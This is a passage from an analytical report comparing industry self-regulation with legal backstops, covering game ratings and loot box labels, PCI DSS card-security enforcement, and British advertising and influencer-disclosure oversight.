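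A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors, with penalties of up to $1,000. The industry sued before the law took effect, and in June 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn*. Five justices held that games are protected speech and that a legislature cannot create a new exception for violent speech. Two more agreed that the law was invalid but would have left room for a more carefully drafted one.

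Justice Scalia's majority opinion cited the FTC's 2009 findings as evidence that the ESRB system already did much of what California wanted. Good compliance with the voluntary code thus helped the industry defeat a law that might have replaced that code. In dissent, Justice Breyer predicted that the ruling would weaken the industry's incentive to police itself and that shops could return to their earlier poor compliance.

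The FTC's next survey, from April to June 2012, comes closest to testing his prediction. The share of children able to buy M-rated games stayed at 13%, and Target turned away all 37 undercover shoppers sent to its stores. Shops did not relax their checks in the first year after the ruling, which counts against the idea that they complied only because they feared a law.

But a year is a short time, and the shops had already trained their staff and set up their checkout systems, so they would have saved little by abandoning the policy. They also still expected the FTC to send in children and publish the results. Legislators had not given up either. GamesRadar's *Bill would legally enforce ESRB ratings* reports that Representative Jim Matheson introduced a federal bill in January 2013 to fine sellers up to $5,000 for each M-rated game sold to someone under 17, although *Brown* made it doubtful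 that such a law could survive in court. The FTC does not appear to have repeated the survey. The ESRB's website still cites the 87% refusal rate, which is now more than 14 years old and was measured in shops, which sell a shrinking share of games.

### Loot box labels

Much of the industry's revenue now comes from purchases inside games. One such purchase is the paid loot box, which gives a random reward. The player pays, directly or through the game's own currency, and finds out afterwards whether the reward is a rare character or something nearly worthless. Researchers have found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, although it is less clear that one causes the other.

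On April 13, 2020, the ESRB and its European counterpart, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), announced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games with loot boxes. The label did not affect the age rating, so a game for three-year-olds could carry it. If self-regulation works anywhere, it should work for a rule like this, because labelling costs a publisher almost nothing unless it puts off buyers. Whether a game contains loot boxes is also a matter of fact, whereas raters can reasonably disagree about how violent a game is.

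Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, tested the rule in two studies. He first searched the ESRB's and PEGI's public databases for every game that either board had given a loot box label and checked whether the other had done the same. Both boards had rated 66 of these games, and they disagreed on 40 (60.6%). The ESRB had left the label off 35 of the 40, and PEGI had left it off the other five.

Xiao considered that figure unfair to the ESRB and asked both boards to explain the differences. In 30 cases, one board had rated the game before the label existed and had no later occasion to reconsider. PEGI invited publishers twice a year to add the label to older games, while the ESRB did not apply it retroactively. Four other games probably had no loot boxes, and one blocked them in Europe. Of the remaining 31 games, Xiao judged that a board was at fault in five (16.1%), the ESRB in four and PEGI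 in one.

The 16.1% figure is the better measure of how well the boards applied their own rules. However, if a publisher hid a loot box from both boards and neither noticed, the game would not be counted because it would not appear on either list.

The worst of the five errors involved *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's highest-earning games, in which players pay for random draws of new characters. Its developer did not tell the ESRB about the draws, and the game went without the label for more than two years. The ESRB told Xiao that its checks after release had focused on content that might affect the age rating, and that nobody had ever complained to it about a missing label. The National Advertising Division can rely on rivals to look for breaches, but a game company has little to gain from reporting a competitor's missing label, especially if it sells loot boxes itself. In January 2025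 the game's US publisher agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC charges that included misleading players about their chances of winning.

Xiao's other study covered mobile games, where loot boxes are much more common. Most of the highest-earning mobile games have them, while PEGI told him that only 2% to 3% of the console and PC games it rated did. From earlier research he compiled a list of 173 games known to contain loot boxes and drew 100 at random. In January 2023 he looked up each one on the US and Danish versions of the Google Play Store, which uses the IARC questionnaire. If a game had no label, he played it for up to an hour to check whether it still sold loot boxes. Only 29 games had the label, and the other 71 all still contained loot boxes.

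The IARC objected that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and applied only to games submitted for rating after that. Xiao had sent it a list of 84 unlabelled games, including 13 found outside the random sample, and it accepted fault for three. The 71% figure and the IARC's three games differ mostly because Xiao and the IARC disagreed about which games to count. The IARC's count is relevant to whether developers broke the rule as the IARC interpreted it. The 71% is more useful to parents, because popular mobile games stay on sale for years and exempting old games leaves most of the market outside the rule.

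Within about three weeks, the IARC had added labels to nearly all of the 84 games. Applying the rule to old games was therefore quick and easy, but nobody had done it until an outsider supplied a list.

### Disclosing the odds, with and without a law

Apple's own rules require App Store games with loot boxes to tell players the odds of winning each type of item before a purchase. China has also required this by law since 2017. In *What are the odds?*, Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023) used this difference to estimate how well Apple's rule works without a law behind it. They played each of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in June 2021 for 40 minutes and, if they found no loot box, searched videos and screenshots online. They looked for the odds in the game and on its website, and counted any disclosure, however obscure.

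In Britain, 64.0% of games with loot boxes disclosed the odds. The figure was 95.6% in an earlier study of China that used the same basic method. Apple's disclosure rule applied in both countries, but only China also had a statute.

Other differences may explain part of the gap of almost 32 points. The two samples were taken a year apart and contained mostly different games. Games also need state approval before they go on sale in China, which gives the state far more power over publishers than a disclosure law alone would. The law also did more to increase the number of disclosures than to make them useful. Only 5.5% of the Chinese games displayed the odds automatically on the purchase page, compared with 1.3% of the British ones.

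South Korea is a useful comparison because it switched from self-regulation to a legal requirement. From 2017 its industry body required games to disclose loot box odds and published a monthly list of those that did not. The body reported compliance above 90%, but *Dota 2*, from the American company Valve, stayed on the list for more than five years. In January 2024 the country's competition authority fined Nexon, a leading Korean publisher, about $8.9 million for giving players false odds. A disclosure law took effect that March.

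In *Better than industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Park (2025) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the first weeks of the law and found that 84.4% of those with loot boxes disclosed odds. That is well above the British figure but below what the industry body had reported under self-regulation. The body had a motive to report good results and may have looked only at the most obvious loot boxes. Xiao and Park also checked only one loot box per game, and nobody had measured the same games by their method before the law. The before-and-after evidence is therefore weaker than their title suggests.

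In the first 100 days of South Korea's law, the country's ratings agency examined 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections. Companies made 185 of them. The government issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases, all involving foreign companies, none of which had complied by the time the agency reported. The agency planned to ask Apple and Google to remove noncompliant games from their Korean stores, so even a public authority needed private app stores to enforce its rules against companies abroad.

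Belgium had a much harsher law but hardly enforced it. In 2018 the gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes were illegal without a gambling licence and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. Some well-known companies, including Nintendo and Electronic Arts, stopped selling them there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. But Xiao (2023) found in *Breaking Ban* that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes in mid-2022. The figure for Britain, which had no ban, was 77% a year earlier.

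Xiao and Park attribute the failure to the regulator's lack of resources. In the inequality, F was a criminal penalty, but r was close to zero for most mobile developers, many of them small and based abroad. Large companies with offices and reputations to protect in Europe may have judged the risk differently. The Belgian case shows that a statute is a weak backstop if the authority has no staff to enforce it, but it does not show that self-regulation would have done better.

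Private lawsuits could raise r without any effort by the regulator. In 2025 a Belgian court asked the European Union's highest court for guidance in a case against Apple, but the parties soon settled, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

### The British industry's principles

In July 2022 the British government decided to let the industry try to regulate loot boxes itself, but said it would "not hesitate to consider legislative options" if protections did not improve. A year later the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies until July 18, 2024, to adopt them. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked whether the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games followed three of these principles, once before the deadline and once after. The percentages are based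 only on games in which they found loot boxes.

| What the game did | January 2024 sample | July 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a parent's consent before a minor bought a loot box | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosed loot boxes on its App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Disclosed the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Disclosed the odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |

Ukie objected to the test for parental consent because it ignored Apple's parental controls. Xiao and Lund replied that those controls usually show a parent only that a child wants to buy game currency, without mentioning loot boxes. Xiao and Lund also excluded games that barred 17-year-olds. Counting those games as compliant would raise the July figure to 12.5%. The dispute over parental consent does not affect the disclosure results, which are poor under any interpretation.

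The 8.6% reflects a strict standard, since a game failed if it gave the odds for nine loot boxes but not for a tenth. The share of games that disclosed any odds is easier to compare with earlier work. It was 63.0%, almost the same as the 64.0% in 2021, so there was no visible effect from the government's threat of legislation or the industry's publication of its principles between the two measurements.

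Xiao and Lund also tested enforcement. In June 2024 they sent Ukie and the government evidence against 81 games that broke at least one of the two disclosure rules. When they checked again after the deadline, 11 games had added a notice about loot boxes to their store pages, some probably because of complaints in other countries. None had become fully compliant, and all 81 were still on sale.

Ukie has no power to remove a game. Apple does, and it already had its own rule on disclosing odds, but it takes a share of what players spend on loot boxes, so removing every game that broke the rule would cost it income from many of its highest earners. A shop that refuses to stock unrated games loses almost no revenue. Apple and the game shops have similar power over publishers, so the difference in lost revenue probably explains much of the difference in results. Card networks, by contrast, have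 a financial reason to enforce security standards, because fraud costs their member banks money.

In October 2026, PEGI went beyond labels and began raising the age ratings of digital-only games already on sale if they contained paid random items, according to Steininger's *Paid Random Items* (2026). *EA Sports FC* and *Pokémon Go* both moved to 16, as VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reports. The decision reverses PEGI's earlier position that loot boxes do not affect a rating, and it covers the older games that the IARC had exempted from labels. A higher rating could also make a publisher lose young customers, which a small-print label probably did not do.

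The effect will depend on who enforces the new ratings. Petryszyn (2026) notes in *Koniec z PEGI 3 dla gier z lootboxami. Europejski system zaostrza zasady* that PEGI's categories have legal force in some European countries but are only advisory in others, including Poland. Where they are advisory, a 12-year-old can still play a game rated 16 unless a parent or an app store prevents it.

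## Payment card security standards

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have a financial reason to enforce their security rules, unlike Apple with its loot box rule. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the fraud losses and must replace the cards. The networks also have great power over shops, since few could survive without accepting cards.

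The card networks enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 requirements covering matters such as encryption, access to card data and regular security tests. In 2006, the networks founded the council that maintains the standard, according to Fortune (2016). Contracts, rather than any federal statute, require American merchants to follow it.

### How the contracts work

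A card payment involves two banks. The issuing bank gave the customer the card, while the acquiring bank processes the merchant's card sales and pays the proceeds into the merchant's account. Card networks have contracts with the banks but usually not with the merchant, so they require acquiring banks to make merchants accept the networks' rules.

In *The Currency of Progress?*, their 2009 critique for merchants, Cannon and McCormack trace this chain through a Wells Fargo agreement. The merchant agrees to comply with all network rules, to reimburse the bank for any penalty the bank incurs because of the merchant, and to let the bank deduct the money from the merchant's card sales. A government agency often has to win a case or negotiate a settlement before a firm pays anything, but here the bank takes the money first and the merchant has to sue to get it back.

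Most merchants certify their own compliance once a year and have their internet-connected systems scanned every quarter. Larger merchants need an annual audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, a company the council has approved. The FTC put the threshold for audits at one million card transactions a year.

### Monthly fines and the bill after a breach

The council does not publish a schedule of penalties. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry sources that put fines for non-compliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Cannon and McCormack found somewhat different figures in the networks' 2009 rules. Visa could fine a bank up to $50,000 for a first violation within 12 months, up to $100,000 for a second, and any amount it chose after that. Mastercard's maximum for a fourth violation in a year was $200,000 for the largest merchants, and it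 seems to have exempted the smallest merchants.

After a data breach, a merchant can owe far more than the monthly fines, because the networks also collect money to compensate the banks that issued the cards. In November 2013 thieves stole card numbers from the payment terminals of the retailer Target. Target agreed in August 2015 to pay up to $67 million to the issuers of the affected Visa cards, according to Mintz's *Target to Settle Data Breach Claims of Visa Card Issuers* (2015). The maximum equals almost 56 years of fines at $100,000 a month. An earlier $19 million deal over Mastercard cards had failed because it did not get the required approval from banks that had issued at least 90% of those cards.

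The inequality from the first section shows how much the cost of a breach matters. Suppose compliance costs a merchant $2m a year and its bank fines it $100,000 a month for refusing. The fines total $1.2m a year, so refusing is cheaper if the merchant never suffers a breach. But if a breach would cost it $67m, compliance is cheaper as long as it lowers the annual chance of a breach by at least 1.2 percentage points. With fines of $5,000 a month, compliance would have to lower the chance by 2.9 points.

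Merchants therefore have most to fear from a breach, so those that think one is unlikely have less reason to comply. Insurance weakens the deterrent further. Some policies cover the networks' fines and assessments, as Jones Day's *Cyber Insurance for Fines and Penalties Part II* explains, but others exclude them. Insurers could restore some of the incentive to comply by charging careless merchants more.

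The networks could also stop a merchant from accepting cards, which would put many merchants out of business. Park and Hastings write that in practice a merchant that breaks the rules can keep accepting cards while it pays small penalties, even when its bank knows about the violations. This resembles the television licence problem that Ayres and Braithwaite described, since a network that disconnected a large retailer would lose the fees on that retailer's sales.

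### Genesco's challenge to Visa

Genesco, an American retailer of shoes and hats, contested its penalty in court, so the public record shows how the money moved. From December 2009 to December 2010, hackers used malware to capture card data as it travelled from Genesco's shops to its two acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third. Visa asserted that the hackers had compromised every card Genesco processed over one year, according to BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*.

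In June 2011 Visa fined Wells Fargo and Fifth Third $5,000 each. In January 2013 it imposed much larger assessments to recover fraud losses and other costs. eWeek reports that the banks passed these on to Genesco, which paid about $12 million through Wells Fargo and $1.3 million through Fifth Third. The fines for breaking the security rules were less than 0.1% of the total.

Genesco sued Visa that March. According to a court document on Docket Alarm, Genesco maintained that it had complied with the standard at the time of the intrusion and that Visa had no factual basis for alleging four security violations. The court denied Visa's motion to dismiss. The companies settled in May 2016, and Genesco recorded a pretax gain of $9.0 million from the settlement. If Visa returned that amount, Genesco recovered about two-thirds of its money, more than three years after the banks had taken it.

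The settlement left open whether the fines were valid. Cannon and McCormack had argued that they might not be, because American contract law lets a party recover its losses but not punish the other side. They expected a test case, and Genesco's could have been one if it had reached a judgment. A small shop would find it much harder to pay for years of litigation against Visa, so the threat of a lawsuit probably restrains the networks only in their dealings with large merchants.

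Another retailer avoided most of its bill because of the wording of its contract. After hackers attacked the grocery chain Schnuck Markets, the card networks assessed its acquiring bank several million dollars, according to Jones Day. Schnuck's contract limited its liability to $500,000, with an exception for "fees, fines or penalties". A federal court in Missouri ruled in January 2015 that money to reimburse issuing banks was none of these, so the limit applied. The bank and its payment processor could not pass the rest on to Schnuck, which gave them a financial reason to care about retailers' security.

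### Compliance between certificates

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the best-known figures on how many firms follow the standard. Verizon's security business is an assessor, and it combined its records with those of five other assessors. The report counts a firm as fully compliant only if every control that applies to the firm is in place, and it defines the control gap as the share of required controls that are missing.

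| Year | Fully compliant firms | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon found that only 14.3% of firms had every control working in 2023. The figure comes from interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual one, and nearly all of the firms had passed an earlier assessment. It therefore measures whether controls last after the assessor leaves, not how many firms ignored the standard.

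The two measures also show different trends. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of fully compliant firms fell by almost half, but the control gap shrank from 7.7% to 4.5%. On average, firms had more of the required controls in place, but fewer firms had all of them. Verizon's totals work out at about 450 checks per firm in 2023, so the average firm failed roughly 20. A firm counts as non-compliant whether it fails one check or 100.

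Verizon attributes part of the fall in 2023 to the extra work of preparing for a new version of the standard. Chance may also have played a part. Verizon does not state how many firms it counted, but its percentages fit about 34 firms in 2022 and 63 in 2023, of which 11 and nine respectively would have been fully compliant. Random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 16 and nine percentage points. These samples were not random, and Verizon does not claim that they represent all firms. A firm may also commission an interim assessment because it expects to find problems and wants time to fix them.

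The pattern of failures suggests that some firms work towards the annual deadline. In 2023, 90.5% of firms met every rule on encrypting card data in transmission, but only 47.6% met every rule on regular security testing, which has been the least sustained requirement in every year since 2014. Encryption mostly keeps working once a firm has set it up, whereas somebody has to remember to run the tests. Security Management's *Payment Problems*, which covers an earlier edition of Verizon's research, reports that some firms waited until the month before a passing scan was due and then found problems they could not fix in time.

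These lapses have consequences after a breach. Cannon and McCormack quote a Visa policy that required a merchant to have been fully compliant at the time of the breach, as determined by a forensic investigation. If most certified firms are missing at least one control a few months before their next assessment, investigators will probably find a violation at almost any breached merchant. The policy makes it risky to let controls lapse, but under it a merchant missing one control may fare no better than one that ignored the standard.

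### Assessors and the merchants who pay them

A merchant chooses and pays its own assessor, as AI companies may also do with their auditors. An assessor that finds a client noncompliant risks losing the next year's fee to a more lenient competitor. JD Supra counted 166 approved assessor companies in the United States in March 2016, so merchants have many to choose from. It also found three that had faced public lawsuits after data breaches, so assessors face some legal risk, though apparently not much.

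A breach at a merchant that holds a certificate of compliance does not prove that its assessor was lenient. Assessors usually examine a sample of systems on particular days, and Verizon's figures show that controls often lapse later. Telling a lenient assessment from a later lapse would require records of what the assessors saw and what they told their clients.

In March 2016 the FTC used its legal power to demand records from nine assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon. It asked how many clients each company had passed and failed, and how many had suffered a breach within a year of an assessment. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the orders, the FTC also examined the assessors' independence by asking whether clients helped to draft the reports and had a say in which systems the assessor examined. The FTC also requested examples of assessments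 in which the client had been allowed to fix problems before receiving its certificate.

Customers' data are safer when a merchant installs a missing control because the assessor noticed it, so letting clients fix problems is not necessarily a sign of corruption. But when almost every merchant eventually passes, the pass rate shows little about how strict the assessor was or how long the problems had existed.

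The FTC said it would use the answers to study the state of these assessments, but it does not appear to have published a report. A list of FTC reports and studies from 2016 to 2026 includes none about the assessors, although the list may be incomplete. The breach figures could have shown whether merchants that passed were safer than those that failed. Without them, the case against merchant-paid assessors is based mostly on their incentives, and nobody outside the industry can say how often the conflict of interest changes a result.

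### Would a law produce better compliance?

Park and Hastings compared PCI DSS with three laws. HIPAA protects health data in the United States, the GDPR protects personal data in the European Union, and NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations. They gave PCI DSS a "success rate" of 32%, compared with 70% for NIS2, 87% for the GDPR and 92% for HIPAA. They concluded that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance.

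The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the four numbers measure different things. The figure for PCI DSS is Verizon's 2022 share of firms that had every control in place at an interim assessment. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings had no such measurements and used a formula:

**success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (number of penalties ÷ number of organisations)**

American authorities imposed 22 HIPAA penalties in 2022. Park and Hastings estimate that the law covered 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives a penalty rate of 0.0000073 to 0.0000088. Multiplying this rate by 10,000 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 91% to 93%.

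The formula treats every organisation that escaped a penalty as evidence of success, so it cannot show that strong enforcement works. A law that never punished anyone would score 100%. HIPAA's score rose to about 95% in 2023 because the number of penalties fell to 13. If the authorities had punished 300 organisations, the score would have been zero or lower. The multiplier is also arbitrary. HIPAA would score about 99% with a multiplier of 1,000 instead of 10,000, and between 12% and 27% with 100,000.

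The GDPR's 87% comes from the same calculation, using 493 penalties among 36.7 million companies. Park and Hastings also cite surveys by the software company Talend, which found that 30% of organisations in 2018 and 42% in 2019 could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal deadline. The surveys covered only one of the law's duties, soon after it took effect, but they at least measured what organisations did. Their results are much closer to Verizon's figures than to 87%.

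The 70% figure for NIS2 is a forecast that 19 of the 27 EU countries would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025. It counts countries that pass a law, and a country could do that without any company improving its security.

Park and Hastings also understate the penalties under PCI DSS. They set the maximum at $1.2 million a year, which is 12 monthly fines of $100,000, and compare it with the $5.4 billion that a company of Meta's size could owe under the GDPR. Their maximum leaves out assessments after a breach, such as the $13.3 million that Visa collected from Genesco.

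Their point about the banks is sound and does not depend on the numbers. The acquiring bank supervises merchants that are also its customers, and it may lose them to a competitor if it imposes heavy fines, so it has a reason to be lenient. If a breach follows, the bank can usually pass the cost on to the merchant. A merchant's bankruptcy or a contract like Schnuck's can prevent this, but the bank may not expect either.

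Park and Hastings recommend an independent body that would monitor merchants and disclose which ones fail to comply. Disclosure would fill a gap, because fines and the results of individual assessments are not normally public. Shoppers have no easy way to find out whether a store protects card numbers, whereas the FTC's undercover shopping surveys named the chains that sold M-rated games to children. But publishing every failed check could help hackers choose targets, so a regulator would probably have to withhold the details or wait until the merchant had fixed the problems.

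### Where the law came in

Several states have given legal force to parts of the standard. A 2007 Minnesota law forbids merchants to keep card security codes and certain other data after a bank has approved a sale. A merchant that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must reimburse the issuing banks. Nevada went further and required merchants that accept cards to follow PCI DSS from January 2010. In return, a compliant merchant is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally.

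A 2010 Washington State law makes large merchants and card processors pay for replacement cards if a breach results from a lack of reasonable care. A merchant is exempt if an assessor certified its compliance within the year before the breach. This is more generous than the Visa policy that Cannon and McCormack describe, which is based on the merchant's security at the time of the breach. Verizon's results suggest that the exemption covers many merchants whose controls have lapsed since the assessment. The exemption gives merchants a stronger reason to obtain a certificate than to maintain their security afterwards.

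The FTC settled its case against the hotel company Wyndham in 2015. According to Francis, the settlement required Wyndham to comply with PCI DSS and undergo annual independent audits. Breaking the card networks' rules could therefore put Wyndham in violation of a federal order. Ropes & Gray explain that a certificate of compliance would satisfy the order's requirement of reasonable security, provided that the assessor also certified a few further points, including its own independence.

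The FTC was less willing to trust a certificate in its case against LifeLock, which sells identity theft protection. LifeLock held a PCI DSS certificate, but the FTC alleged that its security was inadequate and that it had violated an earlier order. LifeLock paid $100 million to settle. Commissioner Ohlhausen dissented, citing the Wyndham settlement as proof that the FTC considered these certificates important evidence. Three other commissioners replied that "certifications alone will not suffice". That position is sensible if assessors depend on the firms they assess, but it leaves companies less certain about what the law requires.

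A company can also face government action for falsely claiming to meet the standard. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, brought a case against the payment company Dwolla, which had told customers that it complied with PCI DSS. The bureau alleged that Dwolla's security practices were not reasonable, JD Supra reports. PCI DSS therefore has a partial statutory backstop. Public authorities can act against deceptive claims and seriously inadequate security, but a merchant that misses one of several hundred checks generally answers only to its bank and the card networks.

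The industry hoped to keep the government's role small. At a conference in January 2015, the head of a company that sells security services to merchants praised the council for "keeping the government at bay", according to Digital Transactions' *Card Networks and the PCI Council Step Up Compliance Efforts*. But the head of a payments trade association said at the same event that major new federal legislation was unlikely, so the threat of a new law cannot have been very strong. According to the abstract posted by Public Citizen, Morse and Raval opposed heavier regulation in a 2012 law journal article, arguing that the private system worked well enough to keep cards trusted and that consumers would probably bear the cost of more rules.

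Retailers objected to the networks' control of the standard. In May 2016 the National Retail Federation asked the FTC to investigate the council on antitrust grounds. The federation argued that the council met none of the federal government's principles for bodies that set voluntary standards, according to Fortune. It also argued that the FTC should not treat PCI DSS as a benchmark for reasonable security, Out-Law reports. The council called the federation's claims unfounded, according to Retail Dive. Retailers had an interest in rules that cost less to follow, but their concern about the networks' market power was reasonable, because a merchant cannot easily refuse terms that all the large networks impose.

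The dispute over chip cards shows why it matters who writes the rules. Chips make stolen card numbers much less useful for producing counterfeit cards, so they reduce the damage when a merchant's security fails. Ropes & Gray argue that the card brands delayed chips in the United States for years. When the brands introduced them, they chose a version that relied on signatures, which is less secure than the PIN version much of the world already used. Merchants could not fine the networks for the delay. In November 2015, eight state attorneys general wrote to the major card brands and banks, saying that the delay in adopting chips with PINs could be considered unreasonable.

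## Advertising and the press in Britain

A British newspaper can leave its industry's self-regulatory body and carry on publishing. British advertisers have less freedom, because the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges their advertisements whether or not they have agreed to its oversight, and public authorities can act against some of those who defy it.

In other respects the ASA is much like the bodies that have overseen newspapers. In each case the industry pays for the body through a levy, and people from the industry write most of the code. Outside members hold a majority on the panels that judge complaints in both industries, so they cannot be the whole reason if the ASA has done better.

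### How the ASA enforces its code

Advertisers pay a voluntary levy of 0.1% on most of their spending on advertising space. Separate funding boards receive the money and do not tell the ASA who has paid, which makes it harder for a large contributor to buy leniency. In the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, chief executive Guy Parker warned that the industry, including online platforms, could not take its stake in its own regulation for granted and had a "funding challenge" to solve in 2026.

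The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members come from the industry, writes the code. The ASA's Council decides whether an advertisement has broken it. About two-thirds of the Council's members come from outside advertising, and its chair is Nicky Morgan, a former Conservative cabinet minister.

The ASA cannot fine anyone. An advertiser that loses a case has to change or withdraw the advertisement. If it refuses, the ASA can name it online and ask newspapers, poster companies and websites to stop carrying its advertising. Such a request, known as an ad alert, could matter a great deal to a company like the ticket reseller Viagogo, according to RPC's *ASA refers Viagogo to Trading Standards for misleading advertising*.

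Ofcom, the public regulator that licenses television and radio broadcasters, handed the routine regulation of broadcast advertising to the ASA in 2004. Broadcasters are legally required by their licences to follow the ASA's rulings, and Ofcom can fine a broadcaster that ignores them or revoke its licence. The advertiser faces no penalty, but it cannot broadcast the commercial.

In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements, and its work led advertisers to change or remove 22,383 advertisements. It published only 298 rulings after formal investigations, according to its *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The ASA also looks for breaches itself, whereas the National Advertising Division in the United States depends mostly on complaints from rival companies. This proactive work took up 5% of the ASA's regulatory resources in 2012 and 45% by the end of 2025, when its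 monitoring software was scanning nearly 60 million online advertisements a year.

### What happens after a referral

Trading Standards, the local government service that enforces consumer law, is the statutory backstop for advertising outside television and radio. It took over from a national agency, the Office of Fair Trading, in 2013. Trading Standards can act against misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair advertising, but the ASA's code also forbids advertisements that cause serious or widespread offence. If a poster is offensive but misleads nobody, the ASA normally has to rely on the poster company to take it down.

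The ASA decides whether to refer an advertiser to Trading Standards, which then decides independently whether to act. One team, run by Buckinghamshire and Surrey councils, handles the referrals. According to the ASA's *Case Handling Principles*, the team first considers whether it can bring the trader into line by contacting the trader directly. It may instead apply to have the website suspended. If neither step is possible or appropriate, the team has to ask National Trading Standards, which funds it, for money to go further, so a prosecution depends on the budget as well as the evidence.

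National Trading Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) records eight referrals from the ASA between April 2025 and March 2026. The ASA made 298 rulings in 2025, which gives about one referral for every 37 rulings, although the two periods overlap by only nine months. The National Advertising Division in the United States made about one referral for every ten decisions from 2010 to 2016. The National Trading Standards team closed two referrals during the year and passed one to another agency. National Trading Standards reported 60 convictions across all its work but mentioned no prosecutions resulting from ASA referrals.

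At least three earlier referrals ended in convictions, all of small traders. The ASA reports that a court ordered FreeFusion, which had also supplied counterfeit Apple parts, and its director to pay more than £5,600. Errol Denton, who said he could cure cancer with blood tests and food, had defied several ASA rulings. National Trading Standards' *Man who claimed to cure cancer with blood test and food fined* reports that he was fined £2,250 and given a Criminal Behaviour Order. The ASA also reports that a court sentenced an alternative therapy company that had kept making health claims after the ASA put it on a public list of non-compliant advertisers.

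The kind of trader the ASA refers to Trading Standards suggests that referrals are rare because bad publicity and ad alerts are usually enough, rather than because advertisers fear legal action. Recent cases include essay mills, fake driving licences and a device that supposedly destroys viruses. These sellers have little reputation to lose and can sell through their own websites, so publicity and alerts do not stop them. Large advertisers usually give in before referral, and do not seem to do so for fear of Trading Standards. Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision* says that legal action after an ASA ruling "has not been a significant worry for most advertisers".

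They expected this to change. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer and competition regulator, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. For a big company, this makes F in the inequality from the first section far larger than it was in the Denton or FreeFusion cases. These fines do much less to deter a trader with almost no turnover.

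### Influencers who do not label their advertisements

Many small advertisers now work through influencers, people paid to promote products to their followers on social media. The code requires influencers to make clear when a post is an advertisement, and failing to do so is probably illegal too. The rule is easy to follow, because the word "Ad" at the start of a post is normally enough. The ASA has checked compliance several times.

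| When | What the ASA checked | Adequately labelled |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 5,732 advertisements by 122 Instagram accounts | 35% |
| July 2024 | Advertisements by the same 122 accounts | 49% |
| July to October 2024 | 769 advertisements from a random sample of 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts | 57% |
| November 2025 | 276 travel advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | 20% |

The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2021) describes the first round. The ASA chose most of the accounts because it had already contacted them about unlabelled advertising, so the sample was not random. It found 24,208 Instagram Stories, short posts that disappear after a day, and judged 5,732 of them to be advertisements. Only 2,014 of those advertisements had clear labels.

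For the larger round in 2024, the ASA drew accounts at random from a database of British influencers with at least 50,000 followers. According to its *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), an AI model set aside 1,715 of 3,734 posts as unlikely to be advertising, and experts reviewed the other 2,019. They judged 769 to be advertisements, of which 438 had adequate labels.

The 57% may be slightly too high because the model could misclassify a well-hidden advertisement as an ordinary post and exclude it from the count, whereas a labelled one is easy to recognise. The experts also gave influencers the benefit of the doubt when earlier rulings did not settle whether a label was good enough.

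In its 2025 annual report, the ASA called 57% "a clear improvement" on the earlier 35%. But the 35% came mostly from accounts with a history of complaints, while the 57% came from a random sample. When it published the 57%, the ASA had warned that the two rounds were not directly comparable. The rise from 35% to 49% among the original 122 accounts is better evidence of improvement, though those accounts posted only about a third as many Stories in 2024 and the ASA had changed its method.

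After the first round, the ASA wrote to all 122 influencers, asked them to promise to comply and threatened them with sanctions. Almost four years later, about half of their advertisements still broke the rule. Some of the improvement may also have come from better awareness across the industry. The ASA could not separate this from the effect of its letters because it had no random sample from 2020.

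The travel figure of 20% comes from the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). The ASA picked this sector because travel influencers had done badly in 2024, and it used a curated sample, so the figure does not show that influencers in general got worse. Still, a large group was ignoring the rule seven months after the CMA gained its new powers. In 69% of the advertisements, the influencer had not tried to add a label.

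Suppose that labelling a post costs an influencer £50 because fewer followers click on it, and that a conviction would cost £5,600, as in the FreeFusion case. If conviction is the only consequence of leaving the label off, labelling pays only when the chance of conviction is above 1 in 112 for each post. The ASA makes about eight referrals a year for all British advertising, so an influencer has no reason to think the chance is anywhere near that high.

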